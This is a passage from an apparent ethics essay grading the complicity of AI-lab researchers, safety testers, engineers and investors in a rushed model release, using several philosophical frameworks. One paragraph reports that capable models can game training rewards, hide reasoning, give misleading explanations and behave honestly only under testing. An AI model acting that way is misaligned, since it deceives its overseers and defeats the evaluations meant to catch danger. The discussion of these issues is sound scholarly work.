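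The critic of frontier jobs also argues that a safety researcher might do more good outside the company, in policy or at an independent research organisation, even if she would do better than whoever replaced her. Lepora and Millum's advice to keep complicity to a minimum supports looking outside first. A defender of working inside can reply that outside research is useless unless somebody at the company understands and applies it. That is a good reason for some safety researchers to work at the company, but a weaker one for any particular person to join a team that already has plenty of them.

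Carlsmith also takes two of the other worries seriously. He has published his doubts about Anthropic, which makes it harder to read his job as an endorsement, though his name may still attract people who never read his doubts. He decided to accept shares in the company for now, while acknowledging that they could bias him. One reader objected that a person who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by finding it unsafe. This objection applies most strongly to a gatekeeper, who might make herself poorer by refusing to sign.

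### Whether lowering the risk lowers complicity

Preventing some harm could at most help to justify the doctor's advice to the soldier, because rape with a condom is still rape. But imposing a risk can stop being wrong if the risk becomes small enough.

Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an alignment researcher finds a way to reduce this to 1%. Some people think that releasing any such model is wrong until developers understand these models much better. In their view, her work doesn't make the release less wrong. If it also makes the release more likely, she has contributed to the wrong, and the reduction in risk counts only in the overall judgment of her work.

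If the wrong is imposing an unjustified risk, her work bears directly on it. Suppose that even a 1% risk is too high. If the developer would have released the model at 4% without her, she has removed three quarters of the risk rather than helped to impose it. But the developer might have held the model back until somebody fixed it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In that case, her work made the model safer but raised the public's risk from zero to 1%, at least in the short run.

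Safety work that lowers the risk reduces a staff member's complicity only if the risk is what makes the act wrong and the developer would have gone ahead anyway. Otherwise the work may justify her contribution but doesn't make that contribution smaller. If the work brings the risk down to a justified level, no one is contributing to a wrong.

The blame formula handles this clumsily. The badness factor describes the wrong as a whole, so if the researcher's project reduces the risk by three quarters, the chief executive's score falls along with hers, even if the chief executive tried to cancel the project. To give her the credit, we have to ask whether the risk would have been higher or lower without her contribution.

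All of this assumes that she made the model safer. Business Today reports that as models become more capable, they can get better at manipulating the rewards used to train them, and that some conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations. She might therefore train a model to stop lying in tests without making it honest elsewhere. Her work would then make the release more likely without reducing the risk. Her good intentions would keep her shared purpose low, but they wouldn't reduce her contribution. She is blameless if she couldn't have known. But people who do her job know about this problem, so she has a duty to check for it.

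### Staff whose advice executives can ignore

Some safety staff neither approve releases nor change models. They write risk assessments and raise objections in meetings, but the executives can ignore them. If the executives would have released the model whatever an adviser wrote, her centrality is close to zero. For the same reason, she can't claim to have made the release much safer.

Her main contribution may be the trust she brings. If the company tells the public that its experts reviewed a model, but not that they advised against releasing it, her reputation makes the release easier. She may not have agreed to this, but after it has happened once, she can foresee that it will happen again.

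An adviser's silence can also contribute, as the neighbour's did once the bank robbers relied on it. Executives might ignore advisers more readily if they expect the advisers to keep their objections private. By staying silent about this release, the adviser would then be conniving at it and also contributing to the next one.

The critic of frontier jobs gives three reasons to doubt that insiders will go public effectively. Companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior people. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company will keep her away from sensitive work afterwards. And there may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so she may keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late. These reasons can excuse an adviser who waits, but they are less of an excuse for never speaking up, since Sharma resigned publicly and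 others described their fears to Axios.

An adviser can still have a good reason to stay. She might persuade the executives next time, or learn something that regulators need to know. But if they have ignored her three times and she has no plan to do anything differently, hoping they will listen the fourth time is a weak justification.

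## Infrastructure engineers and investors

Executives can ignore a safety adviser and release a model anyway, but they can't train a large model without computers or the money to pay for them. The infrastructure engineers and investors who supply these therefore seem to contribute a great deal, though a company may not need any particular one of them.

### Running a training cluster

Engineers divide the training of a single model among the chips in a cluster, which exchange results over a fast network throughout the run. Because the chips have to wait for each other, one faulty chip or cable can hold up many others. The engineers watch for faults, replace broken machines and regularly save copies of the partly trained model, so that they don't have to restart from the beginning after a crash. Other engineers look after the power and cooling.

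Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with about 1,037 megawatts available for its computing hardware in November 2026, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates capacity from evidence such as satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

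Larger sites make it easier to train more capable models, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A shortage of computers slows a developer down. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's admission to investors that it had underestimated how much computing power it needed, which held back its products.

If the wrong is building a dangerous system, an engineer who keeps the training run going helps carry it out, so she is probably a co-principal, like the pretraining researcher. An electrician who wired the building a year earlier is only a contributor. If the wrong is releasing the system or racing to build it, the engineer is usually a contributor too.

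### The team and the individual engineer

If everyone who runs the cluster walked out, training would soon stop, so the team as a whole is definitely essential. But if one engineer is ill, her colleagues cover for her.

Suppose a developer wants to launch a model before a rival does. In 5% of the ways it could succeed, a fault threatens the training run and only one particular engineer can fix it in time. Her centrality to winning the race is 0.05, while the team's is 1. Her centrality to the model's eventual release is lower, because without her the company would probably fix the fault later and release the model anyway.

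If one engineer designed the cluster's network and is the only person who fully understands it, she is more central than this. But companies have good reason to avoid depending on one person, so they usually try to train someone else to do her job.

A safety tester can sometimes defend taking the job because a less careful person would otherwise do it. This argument usually counts against an infrastructure engineer, since with a less skilled replacement the cluster would break down more often and the company would race more slowly. Security work is an exception. Infrastructure engineers may also build the barriers that stop thieves from copying a model and stop AI agents from reaching the internet. A careless replacement could weaken those barriers, so an engineer who does this work well shares some of the tester's defence.

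### What a data centre locks in

A data centre doesn't commit anyone to a particular training run. Epoch AI points out that developers can use the same site to experiment with models, train them or run them for customers. One site can also serve several users, or a company other than its owner. For example, Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to its rival SpaceXAI.

These other uses make the engineer's contribution more reversible, but not necessarily harmless. If one developer stopped training large models, its chips would most likely go to another AI developer, which might train something just as dangerous.

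The contracts behind the data centres may be harder to undo than the buildings. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that Anthropic has about $900.9 billion in contractual obligations, mostly for computing capacity, equipment and infrastructure, with about half due before the end of 2030. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A long pause would be very expensive, because Anthropic would have to keep paying for computing capacity while its customers looked for other suppliers.

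Some of the contracts include conditions or termination rights. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon lasts ten years, but Corey Quinn, a cloud economist quoted in Mint, thinks the companies will almost certainly renegotiate it long before it ends. Executives make these commitments, not the engineers who keep the machines running. So the engineer scores low on irreversibility, even if the company has locked itself into building increasingly powerful models.

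### Why one investor rarely matters

The investor put money into a private funding round and has no board seat. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round at a valuation of $965 billion. A $65 million investment would have been a thousandth of that round.

In November, Anthropic (2026) completed its initial public offering (IPO). It received about $91.6 billion before costs, plus about $26 billion from seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, that bought shares privately at the same price. OpenAI was still private, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reported that it was unlikely to go public before 2027.

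Many steps separate an investor's money from any harm. The company has to hire people, rent computers, train a model, test it and release it. But some of these steps are almost certain. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills will probably spend much of any new money on computing. The distance lowers an investor's contribution mainly through the steps where someone might stop, such as testing and release.

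An investor's money is also easy to replace when plenty of others want to invest. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its IPO, so anyone who stayed away would have left more shares for the others. Anthropic also didn't need the money immediately. At the end of September, it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, with about $71 billion of its obligations due over the following year.

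Investors can still matter a great deal as a group. Anthropic's obligations up to 2030 are several times larger than its savings, and strong demand for its shares helped it raise more. The day before it set the price, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares of its own for at most $78 each, which would have raised up to about $62.5 billion. It then sold about 956 million for $83 each, raising about $79.4 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Any single order had only a tiny chance of changing the price or the number of shares, but all the orders together probably brought in billions of dollars.

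### Investors who are hard to replace

A lead investor negotiates the terms of a funding round, and others often join because they trust its judgment. Suppose ten funds would each put in $100 million, but only if a respected firm leads the round. If only one such firm is willing to lead, the whole billion depends on it, even if its own investment is small. The first people to back a developer with no product may be just as central, since few others are usually competing to invest.

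Cloud companies and chipmakers can be even harder to replace. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer might pay for its shares in computing time instead of cash, and the developer may find no spare computers to buy elsewhere. Mint reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for limited capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Although that is very fast for construction, it is a long wait for a company that hopes to launch a model before its rivals.

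Anthropic's suppliers help it in several ways at once. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and has promised to pay the rent on a data centre in Kentucky if Anthropic becomes insolvent.

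These acts need separate grades. If Broadcom hadn't bought the shares, other investors would probably have taken them, but its equipment would be much harder to replace. Google's promise about the rent may also matter more than its shares, if the landlord wouldn't have agreed to the lease without it.

### What investors can control

Shareholders usually elect a company's board, but Anthropic gives most of the power to its founders and an independent trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

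| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary investors, including the public | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to help the company balance profit with its public purpose | Elects most of the board | None |
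| E | Other employees | Votes on a few matters only | None |

Even if every holder of Class A shares voted to slow down development, Anthropic's founders could outvote them. Large stakes don't necessarily help either, since Amazon's and Google's Class N shares generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The structure also protects Anthropic from investors who want it to go faster.

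A company gets the same money for a share whether or not the share carries a vote, so voting rights don't make buying it a larger contribution. But they can give the owner a chance to prevent the wrong later. A shareholder who could stop a dangerous release by voting, and doesn't, is responsible for that failure as well as for the investment. Anthropic's outside shareholders don't seem to have the power to stop a release.

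Investors without votes may still influence a developer through contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A developer whose funding depends on such targets has a reason to launch products sooner. If Google exercises this right, it could contribute more to the race than millions of shareholders with votes. Google's influence should be weaker when Anthropic has plenty of other funding.

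### Whether buying shares contributes anything

Someone who buys Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange normally pays another investor, not Anthropic. The shares closed at $88.91 on the day the company completed its IPO and at $82.79 five days later. Zinner points out that the early trading didn't change how much Anthropic had raised. A buyer can therefore argue that she contributed nothing, and if she is right, she isn't complicit.

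One reply is that these trades help the company indirectly. A high share price lets it raise more money by selling new shares and makes it cheaper to pay employees in shares. People are also more willing to buy new shares if they know they can sell them later. This is convincing for the market as a whole, but much less so for one buyer. If she pushes the price up slightly, other people may sell and soon bring it back down. She contributes a little, but usually too little to deserve much blame.

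Langtry (2002), in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, offers a reply that doesn't depend on how much difference she makes:

- It is generally wrong to let people carry out a sustained series of wrongs on your behalf if you can prevent this without violating their rights.
- Directors get their authority from the shareholders, so what a company does in pursuit of its mission, in line with its policies, is done on behalf of each shareholder.
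- A small investor can't stop the company from doing wrong, but by not buying shares she can make sure it doesn't do so on her behalf.

Langtry concludes that it is wrong to buy shares in a company that persistently does wrong unless the buyer can stop it and intends to. On this view, a small investor shouldn't buy because she lacks influence, though that is usually treated as her excuse. A large investor who plans to make the company behave better may buy.

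Langtry argues that someone who buys shares on her phone can appoint a board of directors to act for her without meaning to, just as people can authorise things by signing a contract they haven't read. This is a good answer to the objection that shareholders never think about the board, but it is less clear that it works for Anthropic, where the trust elects most of the directors and the founders control the vote on the rest. The directors there hardly seem to get their authority from the ordinary shareholders.

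Langtry could say that buyers accept this arrangement when they buy the shares. But agreeing to let the founders decide is different from appointing them to act on your behalf. A passenger who boards a ferry accepts that the captain will choose the route without making the captain her agent.

The two approaches also treat loans differently. A lender doesn't appoint the board, so on Langtry's argument Broadcom could be more complicit as a shareholder than as a lender. For Lepora and Goodin, making a loan that Anthropic couldn't get elsewhere would be a larger contribution than buying shares that other investors wanted. Their approach is better for grading complicity, because Langtry's argument doesn't show how a person with one share compares to a person with a million. But Langtry's argument does help explain why owning shares in a company that does terrible things can seem wrong even when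 selling them would change nothing.

### The saver with an index fund

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the largest companies in a country. According to Booth (2025), index funds held 18% of the US stock market at the end of 2023. Someone who saves for a pension through an index fund may own a tiny part of an AI developer without having chosen it.

The saver contributes even less than a small investor who picks shares directly. Her fund often buys the shares from other investors, and its manager decides how to vote. NewClimate Institute's *Not all ETF providers are made the same* warns that passive investors hand their voting power to financial institutions that may not share their values. Booth reports that critics accuse fund managers of voting carelessly. If that is true, the manager is more to blame than the saver, at least at companies where outside shareholders'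 votes count.

The saver may not know which companies she owns. She could look up the list, but investigating hundreds of companies is a lot to expect of her, so she is often not to blame for her ignorance. The investor in a private round chose one company and gave it money directly, so he is much more likely to have a case to answer.

A saver who contributes nothing to a wrong may still profit from it. Lawford-Smith, who argues that consumers can be complicit in the exploitation of workers abroad, compares responsibility for complicity with responsibility for benefiting from injustice. The saver might owe something to people harmed by a company whose success made her richer, even if she wasn't complicit in what it did.

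### Working for pay and betting on the race

An infrastructure engineer may be a plan-taker, like the technician who is paid to work on a bomb to someone else's specification. She doesn't choose which model to train and may not care which company launches first, but she can still be to blame for knowingly helping. Her work is also highly responsive, because if the cluster fails at night, she tries to restart training, perhaps only out of professional pride.

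We could test whether an infrastructure engineer is motivated by winning the AI race by asking if she would run the same machines for a weather service at the same salary. If she would, she shares little of the racers' purpose. But another engineer might have turned down a better-paid job because she wants her company to build the most powerful AI first. If her pay includes company stock, she also has some of an investor's motives.

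Most investors don't want anyone to get hurt, and a catastrophe would be bad for them too. But they want returns, and in this industry returns may depend on speed. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company told investors that its main plan is to use AI to improve AI, that it will lose to its rivals if this fails, and that it wouldn't slow frontier AI development on its own. An investor who understands this is like someone who bets on one of two friends racing across town. He doesn't want an accident, but he makes money if his friend gets there first.

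Someone who wants a driver to win a race may not want him to run red lights. He would be just as happy if the driver won because the other one had to stop for petrol. An investor can likewise share a company's aim of winning without wanting it to be reckless. He shares more of its purpose if he hopes it will cut corners to get ahead.

A private investor with most of his money in one AI developer has more reason to care which developer wins than a saver whose index fund owns shares in several. If one developer overtakes another, the saver may gain on some shares and lose on others. She might still want the whole industry to grow quickly, but she has less reason to want a race. Google also has mixed interests, since it competes with Anthropic and owns part of it.

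Investors can't easily plead ignorance of the danger. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic warned them about new biological weapons and about AI that humans can't understand or control. An investor who read these warnings might reasonably believe Anthropic is careful enough to justify the risk. But if he never considered the question because he cared only about the returns, his ignorance is harder to excuse.

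An investor who only hopes the company will move fast contributes nothing beyond his money. If he tells the chief executive that he won't invest again unless the next model comes out before a rival's, he is trying to set the company's pace. If the company needs his money, he may become a plan-maker in the race, even without a vote or a seat on the board.

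## Whether the four roles can be put in order

Comparing the four people at the AI developer requires grading them for the same wrong. Suppose the developer wrongly rushes out a dangerous model to beat a rival, and all four are contributors. If the wrong were instead building the model, the researcher and the engineer would probably be co-principals, and would normally rank above the other two before any scoring.

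The following scores are invented for illustration:

| | Centrality | Proximity | Irreversibility | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Safety tester | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Infrastructure engineer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Investor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The researcher scores high on irreversibility because training methods spread, and the tester scores high on centrality because the release can't go ahead until his results are in. The engineer and the investor are harder to replace in this case than most people in their positions.

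Each measure produces a different order. The tester comes first on centrality and proximity but last on irreversibility and shared purpose. A single ranking therefore depends on how we combine the measures.

### Adding up the scores

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* scores complicity by multiplying responsibility, badness and contribution, then adding responsibility times shared purpose. Suppose all four people act freely and know what they are helping with, so each has a responsibility of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let contribution be the average of centrality, proximity and irreversibility, leaving out timing, planning role and responsiveness.

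If the badness of the wrong is 1, the researcher's contribution is (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.57. Adding 0.4 for shared purpose gives 0.97. The first column of results below does the same for everyone, and the other two change the method:

| | Badness 1, plain average | Badness 10, centrality counted twice | The same, with shared purpose also multiplied by badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.97 | 5.15 | 8.75 |
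| Tester | 0.63 | 5.35 | 6.25 |
| Engineer | 0.60 | 3.95 | 5.75 |
| Investor | 0.57 | 2.80 | 5.50 |

The second column raises the badness to 10 and counts centrality twice. The double counting is reasonable because proximity and irreversibility overlap, so a plain average in effect counts the likelihood of the wrong twice and centrality only once. The researcher's contribution is now (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.475, and her total is 4.75 + 0.4 = 5.15. The tester's contribution is 0.525, and his total is 5.25 + 0.1 = 5.35, which is now higher than hers.

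Neither change alone would have put the tester first. With a badness of 10 and a plain average, the researcher leads by 6.07 to 5.43. With a badness of 1 and centrality counted twice, she leads by 0.875 to 0.625. When centrality counts twice, the two tie at a badness of 6, and the tester leads above that.

This result is strange because all four people contribute to the same wrong, so its badness should affect how much blame they deserve, but not which of them deserves the most. Badness changes the order because the formula multiplies contribution, but not shared purpose, by it. As badness rises, the researcher's lead on shared purpose stays at 0.3 while the tester's lead on contribution grows.

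The third column also multiplies shared purpose by badness. The researcher's total becomes 4.75 + 4 = 8.75 and the tester's becomes 5.25 + 1 = 6.25, which restores the first order. Changing the badness no longer changes that order. The better repair for slight help with terrible wrongs was to use shared purpose to increase the blame for whatever each person contributed. That method also puts the researcher first, the tester second, the engineer third and the investor last.

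But fixing the formula doesn't show that the researcher belongs in first place. With centrality counted twice, the tester still contributes more, and the researcher leads only because she shares more of the racers' purpose. If she had little interest in winning the race and scored 0.1 for shared purpose, her total in the third column would fall to 5.75 and the tester would lead again.

### Whether the numbers can be added at all

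Adding the scores assumes that 0.1 of shared purpose is worth as much as 0.1 of contribution. Centrality is a ratio of probabilities, so zero has a definite meaning and 0.4 is twice as much as 0.2. With shared purpose, we can often tell that one person shares more than another, but it is hard to say what sharing twice as much would mean.

If the shared purpose scores show only the order of the four people, we could replace 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, since both sets put the researcher first, then the investor, the engineer and the tester. With a badness of 1 and a plain average, the investor's total would rise from 0.57 to 1.07, moving him from last to second although nothing about him had changed.

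Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) discusses this problem for concepts such as welfare. Pleasure might have a true zero, like length, while we might only be able to rank experiences of beauty as better or worse. The paper starts from Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem about combining measures with different kinds of scale. Her conditions look reasonable. For example, someone who scores higher on every measure must rank higher overall, and changing a scale's units must not change the ranking. She proved that a complete ranking can meet all her conditions only if one group of measures determines it and the rest never count, even to break a tie.

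For complicity, this would mean that either shared purpose or contribution doesn't matter, which is very hard to believe. Hedden and Nebel think we can avoid this conclusion because the theorem assumes too strict a view of what measurement allows. They leave open which rule to use instead, and suspect that no single method suits every concept. So the theorem doesn't rule out ranking the four roles, but we still lack the weights to do it.

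### Comparing pairs without weights

We could avoid weights by calling one person more complicit than another only if they score at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. D’Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call this approach the Strong Pareto Rule. It settles one of the six pairs:

| Pair | The first scores higher on | The second scores higher on | Settled? |
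|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and investor | Proximity, irreversibility, shared purpose | Nothing (they tie on centrality) | Yes |
| Researcher and tester | Irreversibility, shared purpose | Centrality, proximity | No |
| Researcher and engineer | Proximity, irreversibility, shared purpose | Centrality | No |
| Tester and engineer | Centrality, proximity | Irreversibility, shared purpose | No |
| Tester and investor | Centrality, proximity | Irreversibility, shared purpose | No |
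| Engineer and investor | Centrality, proximity, irreversibility | Shared purpose | No |

D'Ambrosio and Hedden warn that the rule leads to "rampant incompleteness", and it does here. The researcher scores at least 0.2 higher than the engineer on three measures and 0.1 lower on the fourth, but the rule still can't rank them.

Ranking the roles by a majority of the measures would settle more pairs. The researcher would rank above the engineer and the investor, and the engineer above the investor. But the tester would tie with all three. If a tie means that two people are equally complicit, then the researcher and the investor are each as complicit as the tester and so should be equally complicit, which contradicts ranking the researcher above the investor. Majority rule also gives every measure the same weight. D’Ambrosio and Hedden point out that fairness may require equal weight for voters,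 but that this reason doesn't apply to measures because nobody owes them fairness.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss a similar difficulty with health. Suppose one person has a strong heart and bad joints, and another has the reverse. Perhaps neither is healthier, or perhaps one is, but "healthier" is too vague to determine which. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer the second answer, and something similar is plausible for "more complicit". On either answer, it is safest to call one person more complicit than another only when every reasonable weighting gives that result.

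If we average the researcher's scores with the tester's, we get 0.35, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.25, which are higher than the engineer's scores on every measure. So whatever weights we use to add up the scores, at least one of those two ranks above the engineer. Since the investor can never come first either, first place always goes to the researcher or the tester.

### What the rival views would say

The Catholic doctrine of cooperation in evil first separates formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, in which she doesn't. In Germain Grisez's *Christian Moral Principles*, cooperation is also formal if the helper's choice includes the wrongdoer's immoral proposal. A researcher who supports skipping safety tests to win the race therefore cooperates formally, even if she hopes nobody gets hurt. If she only wants training to run efficiently,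 her cooperation is material.

The engineer and the tester also usually cooperate materially, so they need a strong enough reason. The tester is close to the release and hard to replace, but his job is to catch dangers, which is a strong reason. The engineer is further from the release and easier to replace, so she needs less of a reason. Even so, a salary she could earn elsewhere may not be reason enough, given how serious the wrong is.

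The investor's role could be the hardest to justify under the doctrine. His case may resemble that of Tom, who paid for a trafficker's boat. If the investor's profit depends on the rushed release, no other reason can justify the investment. If he would do just as well from a careful company, his case would be more like the engineer's. So the investor might be acting wrongly when the others are not, even though he came last in all three calculations.

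Sharing the doctrine wouldn't make people agree about AI developers. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), fourteen scholars who supported Anthropic in a court case over military uses of its models, share the company's opposition to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But they say many of them disagree about what good AI can do and where its development is heading. They would have to settle some of those differences before judging what wrong, if any, Anthropic's staff were cooperating in. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pope Leo XIV issues encyclical Magnifica Humanitas on safeguarding the human person* (2026) quotes the Pope as placing a particular responsibility on people who work in research. He names scientists, business owners and investors without ranking them.

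Kutz would ask who means to take part in what the company does. The researcher, the engineer and the tester all do their parts in producing and releasing its models, so he could hold each of them accountable for the whole release. The tester can't escape this just by saying he hoped the release would fail, because Kutz doesn't require anyone to want the group to succeed. The tester has a better reply, which is that he joined a project of releasing tested models, and the executives abandoned it when they decided to rush.

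It is less clear that the investor takes part. If he only sends money, he may be contributing from outside. But if he negotiates launch dates with the executives, he is helping to run the project.

Lawson grades participants by how far their role commits them to the group's goal, which puts the researcher above the engineer and the engineer above the tester. The researcher's job is to make the model more powerful, the engineer's is to keep it training, and the tester's is to find reasons to hold it back. All three calculations from Lepora and Goodin's measures instead put the tester above the engineer.

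The three views disagree even about the one pair that the pairwise test settled. Lepora and Goodin's measures rank the researcher as more complicit than the investor, and Kutz would probably agree if the investor only sends money. But the Catholic doctrine might permit her work while condemning his investment.

The three views agree more about particular people. On all three, an executive who orders the rushed release is more deeply involved than an engineer who repairs a cable during training. A head of safety who signs the approval knowing that the model is dangerous has much more to answer for than a tester who reports the danger and has no say in the release. Someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund has little or nothing to answer for.

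### What an incomplete ranking can do

A defender of the scheme can say that people rarely need a full ranking. Hedden and Nebel observe that picking the best option from a list is sometimes enough. For example, someone who is unsure which moral theory is right needs to know which options are permissible, but may not care how the rest rank.

Suppose an engineer can choose between two jobs at the developer, speeding up training or protecting the finished models from theft. The security job would do less to help the company win the race, and it would make the harm easier to reverse, because nobody can take back a stolen model. If it scores no higher on the other measures, she can tell that it involves less complicity without deciding how to weigh the measures. Lepora and Millum's advice to minimize complicity requires only this kind of comparison.

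That is a good defence of using the measures to make choices, but it doesn't help much with accusations. A journalist who wanted to name the most complicit of the four would get three names from the pairwise test, because nobody outranks the researcher, the tester or the engineer on every measure. Hedden and Nebel also think that identifying the top candidates isn't enough for a concept that comes in degrees, since we still need to understand what "more" means.

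### Choosing weights to suit the verdict

Anyone who wants a full ranking has to choose weights, and can choose them to get the answer they want. Switching from one defensible set of weights to another can move the tester from first place to last.

The first choice is the rule suggested earlier, which adjusts centrality by the other measures. Suppose we multiply centrality by one plus the average of proximity and irreversibility. If badness is 1, the tester scores 0.875, the researcher scores 0.75, and the engineer and the investor score lower.

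The second choice leaves out proximity, because Blomberg doubts that an intervening choice reduces blame. Contribution is then the average of centrality and irreversibility, which gives the researcher 0.90, the engineer and the investor 0.60 each, and the tester 0.50.

A critic of safety work could use the first method and a safety tester the second, and each could defend the choice without mentioning the tester. Agreeing on the weights before scoring anyone would help, though people who know the four jobs can easily guess whom each choice will favour. A committee might not avoid the difficulty either. List (2002), in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, extends Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences to cases with several dimensions, and finds a risk that one person or one dimension will dominate.

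The objection is convincing against any claim that the researcher or the tester is the most complicit of the four. It doesn't affect the claim that the researcher is more complicit than the investor, because no choice of weights can rank the investor above the researcher. But that claim depends on the scores, which could be different for another researcher and another investor.

### People who do the same job

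Scores can differ more within a job than between jobs. In the first calculation, the researcher and the investor are 0.40 apart. Suppose another investor is almost the only one willing to lead a funding round, and badly wants the company to launch first. If his centrality is 0.8 and his shared purpose is 0.6, he scores 1.07, more than the researcher. An investor who could easily be replaced, with a centrality of 0.01 and the original shared purpose of 0.3, scores 0.50, which is 0.57 less than the other investor.

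Testers vary even more, because a tester's centrality can be anything from zero to 1, depending on what the developer would do without him. A tester with a centrality of 1 scores 0.80, and one with a centrality of zero isn't a contributor. The tester in the table has a centrality of 0.5, which fits someone who can't tell what the developer would do without him.

Even if the typical researcher is more complicit than the typical investor, it doesn't follow that a particular researcher is more complicit than a particular investor. Comparing even the typical cases requires knowing how easily companies could replace each person and what each of them wanted, and outsiders seldom know either.

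### Grading acts instead of job titles

Because the work within a job varies, it is best to grade what people do rather than the job they hold. The description of Lepora and Goodin's book on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's website presents the formula as a way to assess "any given act of complicity". Lepora and Goodin use it this way in their chapter on the Rwandan camps, where they grade UNHCR's decisions separately.

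The same approach works at an AI developer. A researcher who publishes a new training method does something much harder to undo than one who fixes a fault in a single training run. An investor who threatens to withhold money unless the company launches sooner contributes more to the race than one who buys shares that many others want. A tester who cuts his tests short to meet the launch date helps rush the model out, while one who insists on finishing them slows the release.

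Grading acts also brings the three views closer together. Lepora and Goodin would say that the tester who cuts his tests short contributes more to the rushed release. A defender of the Catholic doctrine could say that his choice now includes the wrongdoers' proposal, and Kutz could say that he has joined in the rush. None of these judgments depends on how complicit testers are in general.

Careers are also hard to rank because they consist of thousands of acts. One of the researcher's improvements to training may hardly matter, but three years of them might produce a model months sooner. Lepora and Goodin take frequency into account, but that doesn't give us a way to total separate acts. Adding up the centrality scores won't always work, as the firing squad example showed.

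She can partly avoid this problem by grading a larger act, such as her decision to stay for another year. She can then ask how much sooner the model would come out if she stayed, whether her colleagues would make the same improvements without her, and whether she is staying because she wants to win. Another researcher with the same job title could reasonably answer each question differently.
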